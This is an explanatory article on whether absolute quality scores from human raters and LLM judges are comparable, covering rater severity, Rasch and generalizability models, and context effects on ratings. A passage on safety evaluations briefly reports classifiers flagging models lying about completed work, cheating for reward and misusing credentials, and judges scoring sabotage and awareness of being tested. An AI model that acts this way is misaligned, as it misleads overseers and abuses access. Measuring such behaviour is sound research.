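# Are absolute quality ratings comparable across prompts, raters and tasks?

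## What a rating measures and which decisions need comparable ratings

An absolute rating is a number that someone gives to one response without comparing it with another, such as 7 out of 10 for an essay or a chatbot's answer. Teachers, referees and shoppers give such ratings, and so do the people and programs that check the output of language models. A prompt is the question or instruction that a response answers. People who collect ratings usually pool them. A school averages marks over essay topics, and an AI developer averages scores over thousands of prompts or discards every response below a cut-off. These uses assume that a 7 means the same thing on every prompt and from every rater. Researchers who work with human ratings have long doubted this. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah quote Mitliagkas and colleagues, who in 2011 called a raw 7 out of 10, in the absence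 of other information, "potentially useless".

Besides people, two kinds of model now give ratings. An LLM judge is a large language model that a researcher asks to score or compare responses. The judge's instructions are the text specifying how to do this, including any criteria. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such judges as a scalable alternative to human assessment, and this scalability is the main reason for their spread. Developers train a reward model to output one number for a prompt and a response, then use that number to select responses or to train another model on them.

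### The parts of a rating

A simple way to think about a rating is as a sum:

score = quality + prompt term + rater term + task term + noise

Quality is what the user of the score wants to know. The prompt term, or prompt offset, is an amount added to the scores of all responses to one prompt, which leaves their order unchanged. It differs from difficulty, which may lower the quality of the responses themselves. The offset changes scores even when quality is equal, as when a rater marks every poem a point higher than an equally good answer about tax. Scores alone are often not enough to separate the two effects. The rater term reflects severity, a rater's tendency to give lower scores than other raters to the same work. The task term depends on the kind of work and the criteria for it, and noise is the variation that appears when the same rater scores the same response again.

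Real raters differ in more than their overall severity. Kishore (2026) models this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for researchers who use language models to mark learners' English. The model treats a rating as an overall mean plus terms for the response, the wording of the judge's instructions, the judge model, and the interactions among them. An interaction between response and judge means that a judge favors some responses more than its general severity would predict. The sizes of these terms can be compared using variance. The variance of a set of scores is the average squared distance from their mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, expresses the spread in scale points. In Kishore's worked example, three models score 120 responses under four wordings, five times each. Differences between responses account for 67.5% of the variance, differences in severity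 between models for 4.8%, and the interaction of response and model for 9.5%. Kishore simulated these data, so the percentages illustrate the method and do not estimate any actual judge.

With the sum in hand, comparability has an exact meaning. Measurement invariance is the condition that equal quality has the same chance of each score whichever rater, task or language is involved. Zhang and Andersson (2026), in *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models*, write it as

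P(y | z, x) = P(y | z)

where y is the observed answer, z the trait that the test is meant to capture and x the group a person belongs to. Their example is a reading test. If two cohorts of pupils with equal reading skill have different chances of answering a question correctly, the question lacks invariance. *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* gives the general form, due to Mellenbergh in 1989, in which x can be any variable at all. For ratings, y is the score, z is quality, and x can be the rater, the prompt, the task or the version of a judge model.

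In terms of the sum, invariance holds when the prompt, rater and task terms do not vary and the noise has the same distribution everywhere. The noise condition matters because two raters can be equally severe on average while one is steady and the other erratic. The erratic rater will sometimes give a 9 to a response of quality 7, which the steady rater never does, so their scores are not interchangeable even though their averages agree. Invariance allows averages to differ when quality differs, as when responses to a hard prompt score lower than responses to an easy one because they are worse.

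*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that nobody can assume invariance even between two language models being tested, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. A model tuned on legal questions may score higher on a benchmark without improving at the general ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Four responses and two raters

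This example shows the effect of rater severity. Responses A and B answer an easy prompt, and C and D answer a hard one. A lenient rater adds 1 to the true quality, and a strict rater subtracts 1. The prompt and task terms and the noise are all zero.

| Response | Prompt | True quality | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Strict rater on A and B, lenient on C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | easy | 8 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
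| B | easy | 7 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| C | hard | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| D | hard | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

When the raters split the work as in the last column, B and C tie at 6, although B is two points better, and the gap between the prompts' average scores shrinks from 3 points to 1. If the raters had swapped prompts, the scores would have been 9, 8, 4 and 3, and the gap would have grown to 5. Nobody could detect the error from either set of four scores. The difference in severity is visible only when both raters score all four responses, because one rater's scores are then consistently two points lower than the other's.

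Correlation, a common check on raters, would not detect it even then. It measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that one set is an exact rising straight-line function of the other. Adding a constant to one set does not change the correlation. The lenient and strict raters correlate at exactly 1, and their scores have the same standard deviation, about 1.6 points, even though they disagree about the score of every response. Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces scores with their ranks, also does not change when a constant is added.

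People and LLM judges can give scores at very different levels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), human annotators and two judge models scored the same customer-service calls. The ratio of the human mean to the judge's mean ranged from about 0.1 to about 6, depending on the metric. On telecom calls, the human scores for safety around irreversible actions were four to six times the judges' scores. For reaching the customer's goal despite speech-recognition errors, they were about a quarter of the judges' scores or less, so a single correction for judge leniency could not fix both differences.

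### What averaging needs beyond order

The usual vocabulary for what scores can support comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. His *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed while still serving their purpose. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, any new numbers will work if they keep the order. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, and the only permitted changes have the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates the principle with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so Stevens would allow only statistics that remain valid after a change from one legitimate set of numbers to another.

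The order of responses alone cannot show which model did better on average. Suppose one model wrote A and D, another wrote B and C, and both average 6 by true quality. If only the order of the four responses is known, A's 8 can be relabelled as a 10, which keeps the order and puts the first model ahead, 7 to 6. Relabelling D's 4 as a 1 instead also keeps the order but puts the first model behind, 4.5 to 6. If the scores form an interval scale, such relabelling is not allowed, and the models stay tied when every score is multiplied by the same positive constant or has the same constant added to it.

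Ratings out of 10 are interval data only if the steps between scores are equal. Stevens thought most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly, means and standard deviations should not be used with them. But he gave the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results, and he noted that the error grows as the steps become more unequal. Recent work on LLM judges is stricter. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* treats its judge's scores as ordinal throughout. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards that average ordinal scores can get the direction of an effect wrong, and that more data will not fix this. It recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the size of the steps together with rater severity. Statisticians have also objected to Stevens's typology of scales itself. In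 *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson criticize its use as a guide for statistical software because this leaves the classical criticisms unanswered and ignores decades of progress in data analysis.

How a rating scale is labelled matters less than whether the conclusion holds under the distortions that are plausible for a given rater. If a rater gives 6s easily but 9s rarely, one point plausibly represents a larger difference in quality near the top of the scale than lower down, so a narrow lead in average ratings is weak evidence.

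Pooling scores from several raters requires a shared scale, with the same zero and the same step size for every rater, prompt and task. Equal steps within each rater's own scale are not enough. Celsius and Fahrenheit are both interval scales, but averaging the numbers 20 and 68 is meaningless when 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature. Similarly, the strict and the lenient rater each have an interval scale, but with different zero points.

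The ranking of items can be quite robust even when their absolute scores are not. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of judging solutions to research-level mathematics, two judge models scored candidate solutions again under two alternative sets of instructions. The new instructions shifted the scores, but the rank correlations between the resulting orders stayed above 0.9.

### What each decision needs

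Whether a distorted scale does harm depends on how the scores are used. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) bases its reporting standard for LLM judges on this point. The standard is to name the target of the decision before selecting the judge, and to report how well the judge orders items separately from how far its scores are too high or too low and how many cross a threshold. The table applies this reasoning to the four responses. As before, the strict rater scores A and B and the lenient rater scores C and D, except in the last row.

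| Decision | What must be comparable | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best response to one prompt | Order within that prompt | A and C win, correctly |
| Filter a dataset, keeping the better half | Scores across prompts | B and C tie for the second place |
| Apply a pass mark of 7 | The position of the mark for every rater and prompt | Only A passes; B should pass too |
| Average over prompts | Step size, and also the zero point if the groups faced different prompts or raters | The easy prompt leads by 1 point instead of 3 |
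| Track scores over time | Zero point and step size at both dates | All four responses average 5 from the strict rater in January and 7 from the lenient one in June |

Kishore expresses this distinction with two coefficients, each equal to the variance between responses divided by that variance plus error. For ranking, the error includes only terms that can reorder responses. For cut scores or comparisons between studies, it also includes severity. In the simulated data, the ranking coefficient for one model with one wording and one run is 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74. Severity adds 0.139 to the error, so the second coefficient is 0.67.

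Choosing the best response to a prompt is the least demanding use of ratings, but a judge whose scores track quality across prompts can still do it badly. In best-of-n selection, a system generates several responses to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall but only at 0.27 within prompts, and its choices captured 21% of the gain that perfect selection would bring over picking at random. Similarly, for responses A to D, a judge that gave 7 to both A and B and 4 to both C and D would correlate at 0.95 with true quality but would be of no use for choosing between A and B.

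Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) use both a pass mark and a filter in *Bloom*, a tool that generates simulated conversations to test how often a model shows some unwanted behavior. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behavior, and they report the share scoring 7 or more, for four behaviors and 16 models. In one analysis of 150 conversations, they also discarded those that scored 7 or more for flaws such as lack of realism, or for signs that the model knew it was being tested, and recalculated the results. If the judge gives a 7 for lack of realism more readily in one kind of scenario, this filter changes the mix of scenarios as well as their realism.

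A pass mark needs one boundary on the scale to stay fixed, but it doesn't need equal steps between ratings. Gupta and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 40 conversations and found a rank correlation of 0.86, which is no evidence that the boundary stays fixed. Recognizing this, they also compared the scores in three bands (1–3, 4–6 and 7–10), which is the right kind of check for a threshold, and found that the judge and humans agreed best at the extremes. But 40 conversations spread over 12 behaviors are too few to establish that a 7 for sabotage is as hard to reach as a 7 for flattery.

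Averages over prompts are safer to compare when every model answers the same prompts. Suppose one model wrote A and C and another wrote B and D. If the same rater scores both responses to a prompt, the rater term cancels in the difference, so the first model leads by exactly one point regardless of which rater handles which prompt. Anthropic relies on comparisons of this kind in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report on that model. A judge scored about 4,100 simulated investigations per model, built from about 2,100 scenarios, on several dozen dimensions, and the card reports the averages. The judge scored nearly every conversation on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also received a score for harmful sexual content. The averages therefore depend on the choice of scenarios, and the card describes them as hard to interpret in absolute terms and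 valuable mainly for comparing models.

Even the ranking of models can change with an evaluation's settings. Anthropic's announcement of Bloom states that absolute results change with the tool's settings while model rankings remain largely consistent, but the technical report's figures show less consistency. It uses Kendall's W, which is 1 when every setting ranks the models the same way and 0 when there is no overall agreement between the rankings. For four Claude models, W was 0.66 when the researchers varied the number of examples and 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluating model did. The same model had the lowest rate of bias in nearly every case, but the order of the others changed.

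Tracking over time is the most demanding use of ratings, because the rater, the tasks and the work can all change between two dates. The Mythos 5.1 system card tracks how often automated classifiers flag misconduct in the training of successive Claude models. For lying about completed work and for rewarded cheating, Anthropic had the same judge model grade every release, which removes one source of change. The training tasks still differed from model to model, and such differences can affect how often a classifier flags misconduct. For example, a third classifier, for misuse of credentials, never flagged Mythos 5.1 on a fixed set of older tasks but flagged 0.43% of episodes over the model's full training mix, which included newer tasks.

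## How severity differs between human raters

The strict and lenient raters who scored responses A to D had known severities. An exam board has to estimate severity, because no single marker can read every script and a grade should not depend on who read it. Eckes, who studies rater behavior in language testing, reports that researchers generally consider severity the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. The two dominant methods are the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity and removes it from the scores, and generalizability theory, which estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from raters as a group. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013) compared these methods and multilevel modeling in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, a report for Ofqual, England's exam regulator.

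### The many-facet Rasch model

Linacre's model of 1989 describes how a rater chooses between two neighboring scores, k and k−1:

log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = quality − item difficulty − rater severity − threshold of step k

The left side is the log-odds of the higher score, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the lower score. Quality is a property of the response, and severity is a property of the rater. An item here is usually a criterion such as accuracy or coherence, and its difficulty reflects how hard it is to score well on. Each step between two scores has its own threshold, so moving from 6 to 7 can require more quality than moving from 5 to 6. All four terms are in logits, so one extra logit of severity cancels exactly one logit of quality.

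Suppose the terms on the right add up to 0 for some response and the step from 6 to 7. The odds of a 7 rather than a 6 are then 1 to 1, so if the rater gives one of these two scores, the chance of a 7 is 50%. For a rater who is one logit more severe, the log-odds are −1 and the odds are e^(−1), or about 0.37 to 1, so that chance falls to 0.37 / 1.37, or 27%. If the chance had started at 90%, the same extra logit would lower it only to 77%.

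A severity that is constant in logits therefore lowers some scores by more points than others. Take a scale from 1 to 3 with thresholds at −1 and 1 and an item of difficulty 0. A response of quality 0 averages 2.0 from a rater of severity 0 and 1.6 from a rater of severity 1. A response of quality 3 averages 2.9 from the first rater and 2.7 from the second, because even the stricter rater usually gives it the top score. Assuming that a rater adds or subtracts a fixed number of points works in the middle of the scale but not near its ends.

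The estimated thresholds can also show that a scale has too many steps. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) uses a corpus of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten items, ranging from negative sentiment to calls for genocide. The corpus's creators merged the genocide item's five original answers into two after finding that the thresholds did not work properly for human raters. On the resulting human scale, all nine language models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested were less severe than the median person, which here means that they called comments hateful more readily.

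### Why raters must share work

The model's probabilities depend only on the difference between quality and severity. If the strict rater scores only A and B while the lenient rater scores only C and D, an analyst can add one logit to the strict rater's severity and one to the quality of A and B without changing any probability. The analyst therefore can't tell whether a harsh rater scored good responses or a mild rater scored mediocre ones, even with more scores of the same kind.

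Responses scored by more than one rater make it possible to separate severity from quality, because a response has the same quality whoever reads it. If the first rater shares responses with the second, and the second with the third, the model can place all three on one scale even if the first and third share none. But estimates based on few shared responses are poor. If each score has noise with a standard deviation of one point, the estimated difference in severity between two raters has a standard error of about 1.4 points with one shared response and 0.3 with 25. That error affects every comparison between responses the two raters scored separately.

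Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, give three to five annotators per output as an example of adequate replication, but warn that this is not enough if groups of raters never score the same material. For this overlap, the hate speech corpus relies on a core of 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each. Without any overlap, the analyst has to assume that all raters received equally good work, as people do when they convert each rater's scores to z-scores. Random assignment makes this assumption plausible for raters with hundreds of responses, but much less so for raters with ten.

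### Inconsistency, central tendency and halo

A single severity value describes some raters well and others badly. To find out which, analysts examine the residuals, the differences between the scores a rater gave and the scores the model predicts. They commonly square each residual, divide it by its predicted variance, and average the results for each rater. An average near 1 means that the rater's scores vary about as much as the model predicts. An average well above 1 indicates erratic scoring, such as low scores for work that all the other raters score highly. An average well below 1 indicates too little variation, which can happen when a rater gives almost everything the same score.

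Central tendency, a preference for the middle of the scale, is a common cause of such uniform scores. Eckes and Jin (2021) study it together with its opposite, extremity. A rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale may have an ordinary average and still shrink the differences between responses. Adding a constant to this rater's scores does not restore those differences. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish address this by giving each rater a separate set of thresholds, the quality levels at which the rater moves from one score to the next. Widely spaced thresholds indicate central tendency, because the rater gives even weak responses more than the bottom score and reserves the top score for very strong ones.

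A halo arises when one overall impression determines a rater's scores on criteria that should be judged separately. Language models can produce the same pattern. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, collected an overall score and three criterion scores for each essay. On one task, one model's scores had a mean of 3.76 and a standard deviation of 1.09 on all four. A halo would produce this result, although matching means and standard deviations do not prove that the four scores matched on each essay. The Rasch model treats the four scores as separate evidence about the essay, so if they all repeat one judgment, the quality estimate looks more precise than it is. High agreement between criteria does not rule out this problem, because a halo also produces high agreement.

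The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent, which Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, call potentially unrealistic. Generalized versions of the model drop this assumption by multiplying the right-hand side by a slope:

log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = slope × (quality − difficulty − severity − threshold)

The slope depends on both the rater and the item. For a response one logit above the point where two scores are equally likely, a rater with a slope of 2 gives the higher score 88% of the time, and a rater with a slope of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. One logit below that point, they give the higher score 12% and 38% of the time. Mignemi and colleagues also add a term for a rater's bias toward a particular response across all criteria, which can account for part of a halo effect.

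Researchers disagree about whether the model should let slopes differ between raters. Sachdeva and Boudol follow the Rasch tradition, which treats poor fit as information about the raters, the items or the concept being measured, and not as a reason to change the model. One number per rater can make scores comparable only if the slopes are equal. In the example above, the rater with the steeper slope is more generous with good work and harsher with poor work, so neither rater is simply more severe. Yet assuming equal slopes in the model does not make the raters equally consistent. For someone who has to use existing ratings and cannot retrain or replace the raters, the generalized model usually describes them more accurately, provided that each rater has scored enough work to estimate a slope.

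### Relative and absolute error

The Rasch model works in logits and estimates each rater separately. Generalizability theory works in score points, and its purpose is to predict how far the results would change with other raters drawn from the same pool. In the simplest design, n raters all score the same pieces of work, and the average of their scores has two error variances:

relative error = σ²(work × rater) / n

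absolute error = [σ²(rater) + σ²(work × rater)] / n

The term σ²(rater) is the variance of severity between raters, and σ²(work × rater) covers random noise and the disagreements that remain after removing each rater's severity. The strict and lenient raters of responses A to D always differ by two points, so they have absolute error but no relative error.

One of Kishore's two coefficients uses relative error to measure the reliability of rankings. The other uses absolute error to measure the reliability of levels, such as whether an essay deserves at least a 5. Absolute error adds variance to relative error, and a variance cannot be negative, so absolute error is never smaller and rankings are at least as reliable as levels.

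Differences in severity cancel out of a ranking only if the same raters score every response. When each response goes to a different rater, these differences can change the ranking and become part of the relative error. Many datasets of human ratings are collected this way, with one annotator per response, which makes the advantage of rankings over absolute scores much smaller.

Song and colleagues applied the theory to 120 essays in Chinese by 30 students at US colleges. Each student wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. The tasks came from the AP Chinese exam, which American students can take for college credit. Two experienced exam raters and seven language models scored every essay from 0 to 6. The models, all since superseded, were four versions of ChatGPT, two versions of Gemini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They received the scoring rubric and sample essays for each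 score. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the ranking coefficient was 0.81 for the human raters and 0.71 for the models.

The study focuses on rankings, but the variances it reports are enough to calculate the coefficients for levels too. With several tasks, the relative error also includes differences in how individual students do on particular tasks, and the absolute error also includes differences in task difficulty. The table gives results for two raters and two tasks of a single type.

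| Raters and task type | Variance between students | Relative error | Absolute error | Coefficient for rankings | Coefficient for levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, stories | 0.286 | 0.093 | 0.184 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Models, stories | 0.345 | 0.190 | 0.244 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Human, emails | 0.504 | 0.198 | 0.298 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Models, emails | 0.345 | 0.326 | 0.373 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

For stories, the human raters' clear lead in ranking almost disappears when the level of the score matters. The second human rater was more lenient than the first, giving higher average scores on all four tasks, by 0.31 to 0.55 points. Adding about 0.4 points to the first rater's scores would remove most of this difference. The models' severity was less stable. One model averaged 4.24 on the first email task and 3.07 on the second, while another went from 3.41 to 3.90, so no single correction per model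 would have worked. However, two human raters provide only one difference in severity, which is a poor basis for estimating how much human raters differ in general.

Based on the same variances, the ranking coefficient for one human rater and one story is 0.57 if the same rater scores every student, but 0.48 if each student gets a different rater.

Agreement between raters can also overstate how reliable scores are when there are few tasks. For stories, the expected correlation between two human raters scoring the same task was 0.75, but the coefficient that accounts for the choice of task was 0.57. Raters may agree about an essay even though the student would have done much better or worse on another topic. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, call this dependence on the task the most important empirical result generalizability theory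 has produced for performance assessment. Adding tasks, unlike adding raters, reduces this dependence.

### Training and drift

Differences in severity between raters can remain after training. Eckes, reviewing earlier work, cites several studies that found this, including one by Lumley and McNamara from 1995. Another study found that the differences persisted in groups of raters over three years. McNamara concluded in 1996 that training should aim to make each rater self-consistent, and that testers should accept stable differences between raters as "a fact of life" and compensate for them. This advice fits the Rasch model well, because the model can correct the scores of a reliably harsh rater but can do little with those of an unpredictable one.

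Training can still reduce some biases. In *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* (2019), 82 untrained raters scored 112 speech samples, and about 20% of the variance in scores stemmed in part from the raters' backgrounds and attitudes. The strongest predictor was whether the rater was a native speaker. A short online training session greatly reduced these influences in a subsample of especially severe and lenient raters, at least in the short run. This result is consistent with the older studies, because these raters started with no training and a rater can stop penalizing an accent but remain strict overall.

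A rater's severity can also change during marking. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated raters' severity in five successive periods as they scored an essay from the Golden State Examination, a test for California high school students. The raters drifted toward the mean severity. Hoskens and Wilson also gave feedback to the leaders of the rating teams, who passed it on, but the comparison planned to test the feedback's effect did not succeed.

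Averages can hide changes in individual raters. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) found that novices, experienced raters and team leaders scored an English essay with similar accuracy and changed in similar ways over time, but the accuracy of individual raters varied significantly from one time to another. Average changes in severity tend to be small. In marking checks for England's 2008 English writing test for 14-year-olds, experienced markers had become a quarter of a mark more lenient on the shorter task by the fifth check, and new markers half a mark more lenient. Measurement Inc., an American scoring company, reports that in a study of drift between rounds of testing, mathematics scoring was fairly stable, while essay raters became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' final scores was less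 than one point on the reporting scale. A student whose essay went to one unstable rater could still be affected more than these averages suggest.

Drift in severity does the most harm when someone corrects scores with a constant. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009) describes how English exam boards add marks to the scores of an examiner who is too harsh but highly consistent, to bring them into line with the senior examiner's. If an examiner starts two marks too harsh and ends one mark too harsh, adding two marks throughout leaves the last scripts one mark too high. Feedback during marking can cause such a shift, which makes this correction untenable, according to the article. A board therefore has to choose between giving feedback during marking and adjusting marks afterward, unless it estimates severity separately for each period.

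More elaborate models can include such changes. In the dynamic version by Mignemi and colleagues, a rater's score can depend on the quality of the previous subject, and the slope can change smoothly over the rating sequence, as it might when a rater learns or gets tired. Estimating these effects requires knowing the order in which each rater worked, which rating datasets do not always record.

### Correcting human labels in AI evaluation

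Exam boards can train career raters and monitor them for years, but AI developers often hire annotators from crowdsourcing sites or for short projects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that a few aberrant raters can do more damage under those conditions. They applied the many-facet Rasch model to data that OpenAI had collected to evaluate summaries of news articles. The 19 sources of the summaries were mostly language models trained in different ways, but also included human writers and a baseline that took each article's first three sentences. Fifteen trained raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

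Agreement between raters was modest. Across 371 summaries scored by at least two raters, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Weighted kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Scores of 7 were so common that they lowered kappa, even though two raters gave exactly the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also stayed close to the middle of the scale.

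The correction changed which model ranked first. In the raw averages, T5, which had learned from example summaries, led, followed by another model trained on examples and then a model trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the others and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say the larger one rose because the severity and central tendency of its raters, especially Rater 10, had lowered its raw scores. Some models without task-specific training stayed near the bottom, so the correction mattered mostly for models whose scores were close.

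There are two reasons to doubt the new ranking. First, most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a severe rater lowers every source's average by a similar amount, and severity should have little effect on the raw ranking. Second, a simpler model with no rater terms also moved the larger human-feedback model from third place to second, so that part of the change cannot have come from correcting severity.

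A further problem is that the researchers fitted the model 19 times, once per source of summaries, because they could not estimate a version that included source as a separate term. Each fit needs its own zero point, for example an average rater severity of 0. If one source's raters were harsher than another's, the difference would therefore appear in the estimates of summary quality instead of rater severity. A single fit to all the summaries, with one severity per rater, would avoid this as long as raters did not treat some sources more harshly than others. The estimates suggest that they may have, since the same rater's severity varied from source to source, although many of these estimates rest on few ratings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The results are better evidence that the choice of scoring model can change which source ranks first than that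 the models trained with human feedback wrote the best summaries.

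## How examples, earlier scores and neighbouring items shift a rating

Correcting for severity makes scores comparable only if a rater's standard doesn't depend on the other items being rated. People who judge a series of items often adjust their standard to the series, so the same recording or essay can score higher among weak items than among strong ones. LLM judges usually see one item at a time, but the text around that item can shift their scores too.

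### Range and rank

The psychologist Allen Parducci described this adjustment in his range-frequency theory. People judge an item by comparing it with a set of other items, and the judgment is a weighted average of two positions in that set. *Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a study of satisfaction with payments, writes it as

J = w·R + (1 − w)·F

R is the item's position in the range, which is its distance from the worst item divided by the distance between the worst and the best. F is its rank, counted from the bottom and rescaled so that the worst item gets 0 and the best gets 1. The weight w ranges from 0, where only F matters, to 1, where only R matters.

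Suppose a rater sees a response of quality 6 in two sets, one with qualities 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10 and the other with 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Both sets run from 2 to 10, so R = (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5 in each. The response is fourth from the bottom in the first set, so F = 3/4, and second from the bottom in the second, so F = 1/4. With w = 0.5, J is the average of R and F, which is 0.625 in the first set and 0.375 in the second. On a five-point scale where J = 0 means a 1 and J = 1 means a 5, the response scores 3.5 in the first set and 2.5 in the second. Removing the response of quality 2 from the second set would make the 6 the worst item, so R and F would both be 0 and its score would fall to 1.

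Adding the same amount to every item's quality changes neither R nor F. A rater who followed the formula exactly would therefore give two sets the same average in separate sessions, even if every response in one set was two points better than its counterpart in the other. Comparing the averages would not show which set was better overall.

Judgments of wages, sweet drinks and other people's personalities fit the theory fairly well. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* applies it to students' satisfaction ratings. A university can count the days students wait for feedback, but students need other waits for comparison to judge whether theirs is acceptable. Some of those may come from memory. If raters also compare items with ones they encountered before the session, they should keep part of an absolute standard even when the set changes.

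### Rating the best speech systems again

Speech researchers evaluate synthetic voices by their mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how much this score depends on the other voices in the test. Range-equalizing bias is listeners' tendency to use the whole scale regardless of the samples' absolute quality.

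They started from a test in which 304 listeners rated 187 systems. These systems spanned over a decade of speech synthesis and voice conversion, including some natural speech. They then ran new tests on the top 50, 25, 12 and 6 percent of the systems, with 200 new listeners. The last two columns of the table cover the 11 systems that appeared in every test, which form 55 pairs.

| Test | Systems | Largest drop from original score | Rank correlation with original scores, top 11 | Pairs that differ significantly, top 11 |
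|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 187 | – | – | 2 |
| Top 50% | 93 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 11 |
| Top 25% | 46 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 17 |
| Top 12% | 23 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 25 |
| Top 6% | 11 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 25 |

The system that lost 1.28 points came from a 2011 competition and finished last among the final 11. None of those 11 had received a single 1 in the original test, but listeners who heard only these systems gave many 1s. High scores were still much more common than low ones, although these listeners had never heard the worse systems. Cooper and Yamagishi take this skew as evidence that listeners keep some sense of absolute quality while they stretch their ratings to fill the scale. Few systems scored higher once the worse ones were removed, and the largest rise was only 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook recording.

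The change of listeners may explain part of the drops, since none of the new tests repeated the full set of 187 systems. The largest drop already exceeded a point in the top-half test and did not grow steadily as the selection narrowed. Comparing two of the new tests gives a better estimate of the effect of narrowing the selection, because their listeners were recruited in the same way. The 2011 system's rating fell by 0.89 points among 23 systems and by 1.28 among 11, a further drop of 0.39 points when the number of systems was roughly halved.

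Testing only systems of similar quality makes absolute scores harder to compare across tests, but it makes small differences easier to detect. In the original test, the wide range of quality had pushed the best systems' scores close together, and listeners reliably distinguished only two of the 55 pairs. Those two pairs kept their order in the new tests, and only systems whose original scores had not differed significantly changed places.

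Adding better systems can have a similar effect to removing worse ones. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a study that retested three systems from a 2013 competition alongside four modern ones. The older systems kept their order but lost a full point each, and a significant difference between two of them disappeared.

This may be why some systems' scores fall over time. Google's speech synthesizer Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in its original 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Cooper and Yamagishi warn that comparing these scores directly is "not at all valid", because the listeners, sentences, training data, configurations and rating scale increments differed. They suggest only that the decline may be a sign of range-equalizing bias, as progress in the field gradually removes bad systems from the tests.

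### Samples with the label "anchor"

Audio researchers try to keep the rating scale constant by including the same poor samples, called anchors, in every comparison. In MUSHRA, a standard procedure, listeners hear several versions of a recording side by side and score each from 0 to 100. The versions include an unmarked copy of the original and two muffled copies, one without frequencies above 3.5 kHz and the other without those above 7 kHz. Anchors do not keep the scale completely constant. In an earlier experiment that Cooper and Yamagishi describe, scores changed with the proportion of good and bad samples even though the anchors stayed the same, as the rank term in Parducci's formula would predict.

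Listeners may also treat an anchor differently once they know what it is. Dick, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding and Analyzing ODAQ*, trained two groups of eight students for listening tests on an open dataset of audio quality. Both groups heard the same training material, including the muffled copies, but the instructor used the word "anchor" only with the first group.

In some trials the anchors appeared beside other muffled versions, and in others beside versions with different defects, such as added noise. The first group of listeners scored the anchors more than 10 points lower in the second setting, where they stood out. Scores from the second group and from 26 experienced listeners were mostly consistent between the two settings. The first group was just as good at identifying the original and grading the other samples, but had apparently learned that anchors belong at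 the bottom of the scale.

With eight students per group, the size of this effect is uncertain. But it is a concern for anyone who uses anchor items to link different raters' scales, because linking assumes that raters score those items like any others.

### Contrast, assimilation and anchoring

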